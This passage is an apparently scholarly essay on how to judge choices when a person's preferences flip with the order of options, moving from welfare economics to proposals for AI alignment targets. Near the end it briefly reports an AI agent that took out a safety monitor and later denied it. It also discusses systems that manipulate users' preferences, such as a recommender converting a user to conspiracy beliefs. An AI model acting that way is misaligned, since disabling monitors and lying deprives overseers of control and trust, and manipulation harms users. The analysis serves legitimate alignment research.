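Multiplying the two gives *v*² = 90,000, so *v* is €300 and *λ* is 1.5. The analyst removes the supposed bias by setting *λ* to 1 and recommends the vacation job because €300 is more than €250. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a similar correction in 2001 for physicians who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient with only the patient's inconsistent survey answers to go on.

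But the analyst assumed Ines has a true value rather than finding one in the data. Another analyst might assume that only the vacation-first order distorts her judgment, perhaps because it makes her daydream about the beach. That analyst would take €200 as her true value and recommend the salary job.

In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

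Infante and colleagues argue that purification pictures each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. To test this picture, they imagine a "SuperReasoner" with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but otherwise ordinary human feelings. A SuperReasoner version of Ines would know everything about both jobs, but she could still find that her reasons don't determine what a day off is worth, and she would still feel drawn to the job she saw first. Infante and colleagues see no principle of sound reasoning that she would break by following that feeling. If rationality required her to rank the jobs regardless of order, she could make up a ranking, but the real Ines would hardly hold that ranking already. Even the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who recommends purifying preferences of mistakes, accepts that sound reasoning need not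 rank every pair of options.

People can sometimes resolve an inconsistency in their choices by thinking about it. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that his choices between some gambles violated his theory of rational choice. He rewrote the gambles so that their common parts stood out, asked himself what he preferred in the part that differed, and reversed one of his choices, feeling that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but they see no reason to think it led to the one correct answer. Ines could ask herself whether she would sell 20 days off for €5,000, but that question starts her with the days off, as the vacation-first order does.

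*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner rational agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons. This answers the objection that purification relies on an implausible psychology. But structural rationality doesn't help Ines choose, because valuing every day off at €200 is as coherent as valuing every day off at €450.

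Infante and colleagues accept a more modest use of the same mathematics. Economists who map unemployment have to assign each job seeker one home, though some people have two and some have none. Nobody thinks this shows where a person with two homes really lives. A physician could likewise use the corrected survey answers as a workable summary. Someone who had to accept a job on Ines's behalf could also reasonably use €300, but Ines has no reason to defer to that figure.

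### Ranking only what she never reverses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid claims about hidden preferences by using only choices. They describe a choice situation as (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the menu and *d* is an *ancillary condition*, a feature that may affect the choice but shouldn't count in judging the outcome, such as an anchor or the way someone presents the options. Roughly, their rule is:

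*x* is better than *y* if, in every situation (*X*, *d*) where both are available, the person does not choose *y*.

Ines chooses a different job in each order, so neither is better by this rule. The table shows what the rule implies for other jobs with more time off than the salary job, if she always values a day off at €200 in one order and €450 in the other.

| Extra days off | Better than the salary job if it pays more than | Worse if it pays less than | Unranked range |
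|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €44,000 | €42,750 | €1,250 |
| 20 | €41,000 | €36,000 | €5,000 |
| 50 | €35,000 | €22,500 | €12,500 |

The unranked range widens as the jobs differ more. With 50 extra days off, about what a four-day week would give her, she gets no guidance over a range of €12,500 a year.

A single exception leaves a pair unranked. If Ines chose the vacation job in every order and format except one, the rule still wouldn't rank it above the salary job. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who picks strawberry jam over any one other flavor, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavors. The rule allows the view that taking nothing is best, because the person chose it from the full range, and the view that strawberry is best, because the person chose it whenever the decision was simple.

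Treating "the vacation job, seen first" and "the vacation job, seen second" as different options would remove the contradiction in Ines's choices. But Bernheim and Rangel argue that if every detail of a choice counts as part of the option, each option appears in only one situation, and nobody can learn from one choice what the person would want in another. They suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision, as a car's color would. By this test, the order in which Ines read the two job offers belongs to her choice and not to the job.

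Infante and colleagues call the basic rule "rather unhelpful." Bernheim and Rangel admit that choices might be too inconsistent to serve as a guide if they counted every conceivable situation. They therefore allow analysts to discard choices made under suspect conditions, such as when someone confused or manipulated the chooser. That would help if the agency had hidden the salary in small print, but not with the coin toss, because Ines understands both offers equally well in either order.

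They also reply that people's choices are mostly coherent, and that the unranked range shrinks as choices become more consistent. If Ines's two values for a day off were €290 and €310, the range for 20 extra days would be only €400. The rule never contradicts a choice that the analyst has accepted as relevant, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs. Ines's choices are coherent within each order, so the rule amounts to treating her as two people and calling a job better only if both would choose it. Anyone who wants a firmer answer about her two offers has to overrule one of these people and should explain why.

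### Valuing the opportunity to choose

Robert Sugden, who co-wrote the critique of purification, would rather judge Ines's situation by her opportunities than by her preferences. His *Opportunity and Preference Learning* describes the failures of standard choice theory as "systemic", not just the results of errors. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), he proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, on the grounds that opportunity and responsibility have moral value.

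On this view, the agency serves Ines well if it offers her both jobs and lets her choose. Hiding the vacation job would take away something she might have wanted, while changing the order takes nothing away. Infante and colleagues add that citizens who know that context affects their choices might still want public officials to respect those choices. Ines could know that she would have chosen differently after another coin toss and still object if an official overruled her.

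Sugden also considered whether a market can meet this standard when people's preferences are incoherent. In his model, rational traders compete for profits by trading with consumers who aren't rational. Suppose a trader buys a day off from Ines for a little over €200 when she values it at €200, then sells it back for a little under €450 when she values it at €450. A rival could win her business by paying her more or charging her less, which would narrow the gap between the two prices. The model economy satisfies the opportunity criterion in equilibrium.

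The criterion does little to help judge how the agency should present the offers, because Ines has the same two opportunities in either order. It is also hard to apply to a change that adds one option and removes another. *Taking psychology seriously*, which draws on a psychological theory of motivation, calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but insufficient. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* instead starts with a presumption in favor of people's choices and lets evidence about their welfare override it, since people can choose ends that make their lives go worse. Thoma (2020) doubts that Sugden needed to abandon preferences, because Bernheim and Rangel's approach can withstand his criticism.

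Sugden replies that welfare economists can address Ines and her fellow citizens directly, as people who each want room to choose, instead of imagining that they advise a benevolent planner who decides what is good for her. This is a good reason for others to leave the decision to Ines, but it doesn't help her make it.

### Options on a par and the role of commitment

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that some choices are hard because neither option is better, yet the two aren't equally good.

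Suppose Ines has thought about both jobs and finds neither better. The firm offering the salary job then adds €500 a year to its offer. The improved salary job is clearly better than the original one, but she may still not find it better than the vacation job. If the two original jobs had been exactly equal in value, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other. Chang concludes that such options stand in a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls *on a par*. They differ in value, but the difference doesn't favor either one. Lemon sorbet and apple pie, two very different pleasures of roughly similar value, can differ in this way.

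A range of acceptable values for a day off would also explain Ines's reaction, since €5,500 for 20 days is €275 a day, still between €200 and €450. Some philosophers therefore think it is indeterminate, or vague, which option is better. Chang replies that people could then always settle the matter arbitrarily, which fails to explain why choosing a career feels like more than tossing a coin. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she also argues that these cases aren't borderline uses of a vague word. Ines's choices alone can't show which view is right, because she would hesitate over the same offers on either view.

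Chang also thinks that when options are on a par, people can create a new reason to choose one by committing themselves to something it offers. Ines might commit herself to having time for music. The extra days off would then give her a new reason to take the vacation job, which could make it the job she has most reason to take. She could instead *drift* into a job because it is the easiest path or would please her parents. Chang considers drifting rational too, but it creates no new reason.

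On this account, the authority of Ines's preference depends on whether she stands behind it, not on how long she has had it. She is drifting if she takes the job with more vacation only because she saw it first. But if she commits to a life with more free time, her preference has authority even though she didn't have it the day before.

It may seem mysterious that people can create reasons simply by willing them. Chang's *Do We Have Normative Powers* takes up this objection and argues that social norms, moral principles, human interests and values don't adequately explain such a power. Her *Hard Choices* replies that the power is familiar from ordinary life, as when someone commits to a partner or a cause. Her *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* distinguishes such commitments from promises, which give people reasons only because they already have reason to keep promises. The power works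 only when a person's other reasons leave the options on a par, so nobody can use it to create a good reason for murder. According to Pettit's *On Three Dogmas of Normativity* (2023), at least two of the three claims in Chang's wider argument are defensible, but on a different, naturalistic account of reasons.

The coin toss raises a further problem because the order of the offers might also influence what Ines commits to. Chang holds that the commitment creates the reason, so the reason would seem to count no matter what prompted the commitment. But people can withdraw a commitment when they can no longer put themselves behind it. If Ines learned how much the order had swayed her, she could ask whether she still wanted to organize her life around free time.

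### Building the preference with her

Other people can help Ines construct a preference without claiming to uncover one she already had. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) proposed this in *Valuing Environmental Resources* for surveys that ask what people would pay to protect something without a market price, such as a lake. They argue that people have strong values about nature but don't hold them as dollar amounts.

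As evidence, they cite a 1979 study in which people compared the seriousness of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, the first group rated a death from alcohol as 0.91 times as serious as its standard and the second as 0.89 times, which implies values of $910,000 and $8,900. Across all 34 causes, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.94. People had a consistent view of which deaths were worse but apparently had no dollar values for them.

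Gregory and colleagues therefore want those who run such surveys to work as architects instead of archaeologists, and to build "a defensible expression of value." They can't check the result against a true value, so they judge the process. It should cover everything that matters to people, leave out what is irrelevant to the decision, and separate questions of fact, which experts answer, from questions of value.

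For a polluted lake, an analyst would meet three to ten groups of people with a stake in it. They would list what they care about, such as scenery, health and fishing jobs, then score each item and decide how much weight to give it. The analyst would convert the total into dollars using an item with a known price, such as a ton of lost fish, then vary the scores and weights to see which ones affect the total most.

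An adviser could do something similar with Ines by asking how she would spend 20 more days off. Suppose she would spend ten with her parents and ten at home, and after some thought she values these at €350 and €200 a day. Together they are worth €5,500 to her, more than the €5,000 pay cut, so she should take the vacation job. The adviser would then test these numbers. If a day at home were worth less than €150, the salary job would be better, so she should think more carefully about whether a day at home is worth that much to her. The adviser should also check that her answers are consistent. If she thinks one improvement is twice as good as a second, and the second four times as good as a third, she should agree that the first is eight times as good as the third.

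One objection is that the adviser influences the result. If the conversation had begun with what Ines could do with €5,000, she might have put a lower value on her days at home. The students choosing a mode of transport also gave different weights depending on the method. Gregory and colleagues concede that every method of eliciting values affects those values. They reply that their process records what people considered, so others can examine and challenge it, whereas naming a single price leaves no record of the reasons behind it.

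The process also needs skilled analysts, may be expensive, and draws on fewer than 100 people, compared with hundreds or thousands in an ordinary survey. Some people find it repugnant to put numbers on nature. Gregory and colleagues answer that people would otherwise make the same trade-offs without stating them, though they accept that this won't satisfy everyone. They also cite encouraging evidence that the method reduces disagreement between polarized groups. That would be reassuring if each group had learned from the other, but less so if both had adopted the analyst's way of dividing up the problem.

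Ines can test her adviser's influence by repeating the exercise with another adviser who starts from the other job. If she reaches the same decision for reasons she still accepts, she has a better basis for it than the coin toss gave her. If she doesn't, she can check the record to see which of her judgments changed and decide which she is willing to stand by.

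## Proposals for what AI systems should be aligned to

A human adviser can leave the final decision to Ines, but suppose she asks an AI assistant to look for jobs, negotiate, and accept an offer while she is busy moving. The developer has to train the assistant toward some goal, which researchers call its *alignment target*. The obvious target, whatever Ines wants, doesn't settle which job the assistant should accept, because she values a day off at €200 when she sees the salary job first and at €450 when she sees the vacation job first.

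### Inferring a fixed reward

Many alignment methods assume that a person has a *reward function*, which gives every outcome a number, and try to infer it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers it from what people do, and RLHF from how they compare answers. Both methods need the reward function to stay the same while the system learns, and need people's choices to depart from it only through random error.

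According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common model of that error is *Boltzmann rationality*. It makes the probability of choosing an option *c* proportional to

exp(*β* × *U*(*c*))

where *U* is the option's expected utility and *β* is how reliably the person picks the better option. At *β* = 0 the person chooses at random, and as *β* grows the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and *β* = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

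If a day off is worth *v* euros to Ines, the vacation job is better than the salary job by 20*v* − 5,000 euros. The model then gives

P(vacation job) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(20*v* − 5,000)))

Suppose the assistant's designers have set *β* to 0.001 per euro, and it watches her choose between these two jobs many times. She always takes the job she sees first.

| How often the vacation job comes first | How often she chooses it | Inferred value of a day off |
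|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | €195 |
| 50% | 50% | €250 |
| 75% | 75% | €305 |
| 90% | 90% | €360 |

The inferred value depends on how often the job site lists each offer first. Further observations would make the assistant more certain of that value without making Ines's trade-off any more settled. This is a problem for systems that are supposed to ask the user when they are unsure of the reward, because they would stop asking.

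The designers could add the order of the offers to the model. The assistant would then learn both values, €200 and €450, but the designers would still have to decide which one reflects a bias. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss letting the system learn people's biases along with their preferences. They cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favoring simpler explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that people are trying to get what they like least. In the formula, if *U* and *β* both change sign, their product stays the same, so a person who reliably seeks outcomes they like makes the same choices as someone with the opposite tastes who reliably seeks outcomes they dislike.

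Another option is to store a range, €200 to €450, instead of a single value. The assistant would then recognize that it can't rank Ines's two offers.

### Aiming at what people would want after reflection

Designers could instead aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a well-known version, *coherent extrapolated volition*, in 2004. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) classify it as a *privileged reward*, a single reward function that designers treat as correct and use to judge everything.

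This works only if reflection leads a person to much the same conclusion wherever it starts, and if the system can predict that conclusion. The first condition is plausible for mistakes about facts, such as a misread offer. It is less plausible for the value of a day off, since two careful advisers could lead Ines to different figures. Someone would then have to choose the process of reflection, and that choice would determine the trade-off. The prediction would also be hard to check because, as Carroll and colleagues note, people may never reach the states of mind they aspire to.

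Even optimizing the right reward can have strange results. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. An assistant that maximizes his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then dislike that life, which scores −10 per period under his new preferences.

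### Norms suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against aligning AI systems to preferences, which they say people construct from more basic reasons and values. Some values may be impossible to measure on a common scale, so a single reward function may not represent even one person's values. Learning a reward therefore suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. A general assistant serves people whose preferences change over time and conflict across contexts, so it isn't clear what matching those preferences would mean.

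They would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its social role. The standards for a narrow system would be criteria for its task, and the standard for a general assistant would be the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on its standards. This would produce many systems that follow different norms, rather than one system that serves humanity's combined preferences.

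This approach can guide an assistant even when the user has no trade-off rate. A good career agent tells clients about every serious offer, discloses any commission, and asks them before accepting a job. None of these duties depends on what a day off is worth to Ines. An assistant that followed them would show her both offers, perhaps mention that the order of the offers seems to affect her choice, and wait for her answer.

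Role norms don't settle everything. If the offers expire tonight and Ines is on a plane, the duty to ask her doesn't help. Good advisers also disagree about whether to recommend an option or only describe it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad review and research agenda, not a decisive case for any one claim.

Developers would also have to ask people what the norms should be, and the answers could depend on how they ask. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize developers for confusing judgments about a particular norm with overall preferences. Developers could therefore ask people whether an AI's response meets the standard for a good career adviser, rather than which of two responses is better. This might produce steadier judgments, but it needs testing, since wording seemed to affect even some of the harm ratings in PluriHarms.

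### When the system changes the reward

Carroll and colleagues keep reward functions but let the AI system's actions change them. (Micah Carroll is also an author of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, so the two papers aren't independent.) The standard model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions, probabilities for what follows each action, and one reward function. Their version adds a set of *cognitive states*, which include a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state *θ* has its own reward function, and an action *a* can change both the world *s* and the person:

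*T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

This is the probability that the next world state is *s*′ and the next cognitive state is *θ*′. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Under his original preferences, each showing is worth −100. The first showing makes him a believer, and under a believer's preferences each showing is worth +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the totals over three steps are as follows.

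| Whose preferences count | Show conspiracy theories every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's original ones | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's as a believer | 300 | 0 |

A recommender that maximizes clicks over time roughly follows the first row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. It would convert Bob, since the later gains outweigh the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to judging everything by a person's final preferences, because annotators judge answers after reading them. By that standard, converting Bob is worthwhile even if the system acts only once.

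Using Bob's original preferences protects him here. But if he had already believed conspiracy theories when the developer learned his reward function, the system would keep showing them to him, and would try to revive his interest if he later lost it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. Others include using the preferences people would have developed without the system, banning all influence, and looking only one step ahead. In at least some of their examples, each objective either rewards influence that people would probably object to or makes the system too cautious to be useful. For instance, looking only one step ahead rewards showing clickbait, because clickbait gets attention now and the loss of trust comes later.

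The numbers alone don't determine whose preferences should count. The same table could describe a child who hates violin practice at first and later loves it, and many parents would want the teacher to persist. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that changing the story, but not the mathematics, can make the influence look desirable.

### No worse than doing nothing

One of the eight objectives, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, avoids choosing between reward functions. They call a policy *π* *unambiguously desirable* if

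EU_*θ*(*π*) ≥ EU_*θ*(inaction) for every *θ*

Here EU_*θ* is the expected total reward, using the reward function of cognitive state *θ* at every step. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails the test because it scores −300 under his original preferences, while inaction scores 0.

Ines values a day off at €200 in one preference state and €450 in the other. Suppose she has the salary job and will keep it if the assistant does nothing. The table shows what each policy is worth to her compared with keeping that job.

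| What the assistant does | At €200 a day | At €450 a day | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves her to a job with 20 more days off for €5,000 less | −€1,000 | +€4,000 | No |
| Moves her to a job with 20 more days off for €3,000 less | +€1,000 | +€6,000 | Yes |
| Nothing | €0 | €0 | Yes |

Inaction always passes because the test compares it with itself, so it can't come out worse. This is true for any set of reward functions, even if Ines's situation gets worse while the assistant does nothing.

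Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that no other passing policy is at least as good as the chosen one by every reward function and better by at least one. In the table, this rules out doing nothing, because the job that pays €3,000 less is better at both values. But if the only alternative is the job that pays €5,000 less, doing nothing is the only policy left, as it is with Bob.

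The test resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, but their rule leaves Ines's two original offers unranked. When her trade-off is unsettled, this test favors whichever job she already has. If she starts with the vacation job, moving to the salary job gains her €1,000 at the lower value and loses her €4,000 at the higher one, so that move also fails the test.

The test also considers every set of preferences Ines could come to have, including those that only manipulation would produce, and an option fails if she would reject it under any one of them. If the assistant could persuade her that days off are worthless, the job that pays €3,000 less would also fail.

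Applying the test requires knowing all of a person's possible reward functions and how they change, which Carroll and colleagues assume for the sake of argument. It also requires defining what counts as inaction. If Ines has asked the assistant to find her a job, doing nothing could mean letting both offers expire. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when inaction is the only option that passes the test, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

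### Limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume that AI systems will inevitably influence preferences. They expect the inaction test to favor doing nothing in many real situations, and they would instead limit how a system may change people. Their model has five variables at each time *t*.

| Variable | What it represents | In Ines's case |
|---|---|---|
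| *x*_t | The world | The offers and their deadlines |
| *θ*_t | The person's preferences | How much she wants rest, money and time for music |
| *b*_t | The person's beliefs about the world | Whether she thinks employers will negotiate over vacation |
| *a*_t | The system's action | Recommending a job |
| *m*_t | The way the system presents things | Which offer comes first |

Preferences have four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments such as a person's identity, and abstract values. Separating *a*_t from *m*_t is useful because designers control the presentation, and the order of the offers reverses Ines's preference.

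The system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole sequence of events, *τ*, which it can only estimate. Kanwal and Tran add five constraints, which they call meta-preferences.

*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers. *D*_coh measures how strongly the layers favor different actions at one time, and the sum of *γ*^t × *D*_coh over time must stay below a limit *ε*_coh. The factor *γ* is at most 1, and a value below 1 gives later conflicts less weight.

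*Reflective endorsement* requires that dissatisfaction with *τ*, judged by the person's preferences at the final time *T*, stay below a limit *ε*_refl.

*Bounded influence* compares the person's average preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. The gap must never exceed *δ*_max, and the sum of the gaps over time must not exceed a budget *B*. Suppose that, without the assistant, Ines would value a day off at €300 every month.

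| Month | With the assistant | Gap | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €300 | €0 | €0 |
| 2 | €320 | €20 | €20 |
| 3 | €350 | €50 | €70 |
| 4 | €390 | €90 | €160 |

If *δ*_max is €100 and *B* is €200, the assistant is within both limits. If *B* is €150, the assistant exceeds the budget in the fourth month.

Of the other two constraints, *epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences don't grow, on average. *Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the system to keep more of a person's options open when it is less sure what the person wants. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this last constraint, but it fits Ines's problem best. The assistant could ask both employers for another week, or favor a contract she can leave easily.

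The influence formula needs more work. Kanwal and Tran describe *δ*_max as a limit on how fast preferences shift, but it limits the size of the gap, so a sudden jump to €390 in the second month would be as acceptable as a gradual rise. The budget also counts a lasting change again every month, so a single shift of €20 would use up a budget of €200 in ten months, even if Ines welcomed the shift. The formula can also miss influence because it uses averages. If the assistant randomly pushed her to either €200 or €450, her average would be €325, and the measured influence would be zero if that were also the baseline.

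A system can satisfy the endorsement constraint by changing people until they approve, which is the same weakness as in judging Bob by his final preferences. The limit on influence is needed to rule this out.

### What to measure and who sets the limits

Applying these constraints would require both measurements and decisions about what is acceptable.

| Constraint | What to measure | What to decide |
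|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Which job each layer of Ines's preferences favors | How much inner conflict is acceptable |
| Later endorsement | Whether she would undo the choice | When to ask, and how much regret is acceptable |
| Influence | Her trade-offs with and without the assistant | The baseline, *B* and *δ*_max |
| Factual accuracy | Her beliefs compared with reliable evidence | What counts as reliable |
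| Empowerment | Which options stay open to her | How unsure the assistant must be before it holds back |

Kanwal and Tran suggest ways to calculate some of these. To measure coherence, for example, a developer could count how many pairs of jobs two layers rank in opposite orders. Obtaining the rankings is harder. They accept that asking people about their preferences also helps to form them, so a developer who measured *θ*_t with a choice task and with a matching task could get two different results.

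A randomized experiment like the one proposed for the headphones could estimate how much the assistant influences a group of users on average, but not how much it had changed Ines.

The right baseline varies too. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for educational software, the comparison could be with a human tutor. They also admit that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when someone is already on a harmful path, as with addiction.

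Kanwal and Tran don't say who should set the limits, though they want these value judgments to be explicit. Carroll and colleagues expect developers to have strong economic incentives that often conflict with users' well-being, so developers may choose loose limits if they set them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose negotiated standards, which would give users and others a say. Kanwal and Tran also argue that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tool that Ines uses once would need fewer checks than an assistant that advises her for years.

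### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people prefer.

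Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage relevant to unsettled preferences. In it, OpenAI rejects both purely literal obedience and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. It can raise such points, for example when a user may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

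OpenAI thus wants models to help people reflect, but not to act on a prediction of what they would conclude. An assistant that followed this passage could tell Ines about the effect of the order and ask how she would spend the extra days. It would not accept the vacation job for her based only on an expectation that she would come around to it. This is close to a role norm, except that OpenAI writes the standards itself. It has asked the public where they disagree with those standards.

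The Model Spec also includes defaults, which apply when people haven't said what they want. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a request for code, where the user may or may not also want an explanation. It argued that fixed defaults make models more predictable than working out each answer from general principles. To avoid paternalism, it made as many instructions as possible easy to override, even implicitly. Defaults are practical for users without a settled preference, but these users may then accept a trade-off that the company chose, as happened when ParetoChat interpreted "balancing" as equal weights.

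That version also told models to default to inaction when two of the highest-level principles conflict. Carroll and colleagues' test has the same fallback, but for conflicts between one person's possible preferences rather than between OpenAI's principles.

OpenAI's red-line principles, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged, rule out using its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Someone has to judge what counts as manipulation, and listing one job before another probably wouldn't qualify. Under Kanwal and Tran's budget, any shift the order caused would count, whatever the intent.

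Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email seems fairly easy, since many people would regret sending it, but Ines could think for a week and still not know which job she wants.

Other developers, including Microsoft and Anthropic, publish similar documents. Microsoft released its document in September 2026, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz compares the constitution with OpenAI's approach and finds that Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI emphasizes rules. All of these documents describe intended behavior, which the models may not always follow. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. OpenAI had disclosed an example a week before the update, when an agent it built took out a safety monitor and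 later denied this.

### The objection from paternalism

Defenders of preference-based targets can reply that every alternative lets someone other than the user decide what is good for the user. If Ines tells the assistant to take the vacation job and it hesitates because her preference depends on the order, it is giving a theory about her mind more weight than her instruction. Experimenters can shift many close choices, so a company wanting to overrule its users could often find evidence that their preferences are unstable. Stated wishes also have a practical advantage, because Ines can see whether the assistant followed them and correct it if it didn't.

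Carroll and colleagues give an example that complicates this defense. Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both are stated wishes, so respecting what she says doesn't determine which one the assistant should follow. If it always follows the latest, she can never use it to hold herself to an earlier decision.

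They also argue that a system trained to satisfy preferences isn't necessarily deferential. If the assistant's goal is Alice's future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up satisfied, but the assistant has helped create the preferences it satisfies.

The other proposals have their own replies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the people affected agree on the standards, so that a developer couldn't impose its own idea of the user's good. A standard for good assistants would presumably include following clear instructions. Kanwal and Tran restrict what a system may do to people's preferences, and their constraint on beliefs applies to factual errors, not moral disagreements. But they think intervention may be necessary when existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, which is the kind of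 exception that defenders of stated wishes fear.

The charge of paternalism is most serious for targets based on reflection, if the system acts on its prediction instead of the user's instruction. It is much weaker against limits on influence, which mainly restrict the developer. A developer could adopt such limits and still have the assistant follow explicit instructions. In Ines's case, the assistant would list the two jobs in random order, tell her that the order has swayed her before, and accept whichever one she names. If she only says "take the better one," she hasn't stated a trade-off for it to follow. It has to ask her or use a rule she approved in advance, such as keeping both offers open as long as possible.
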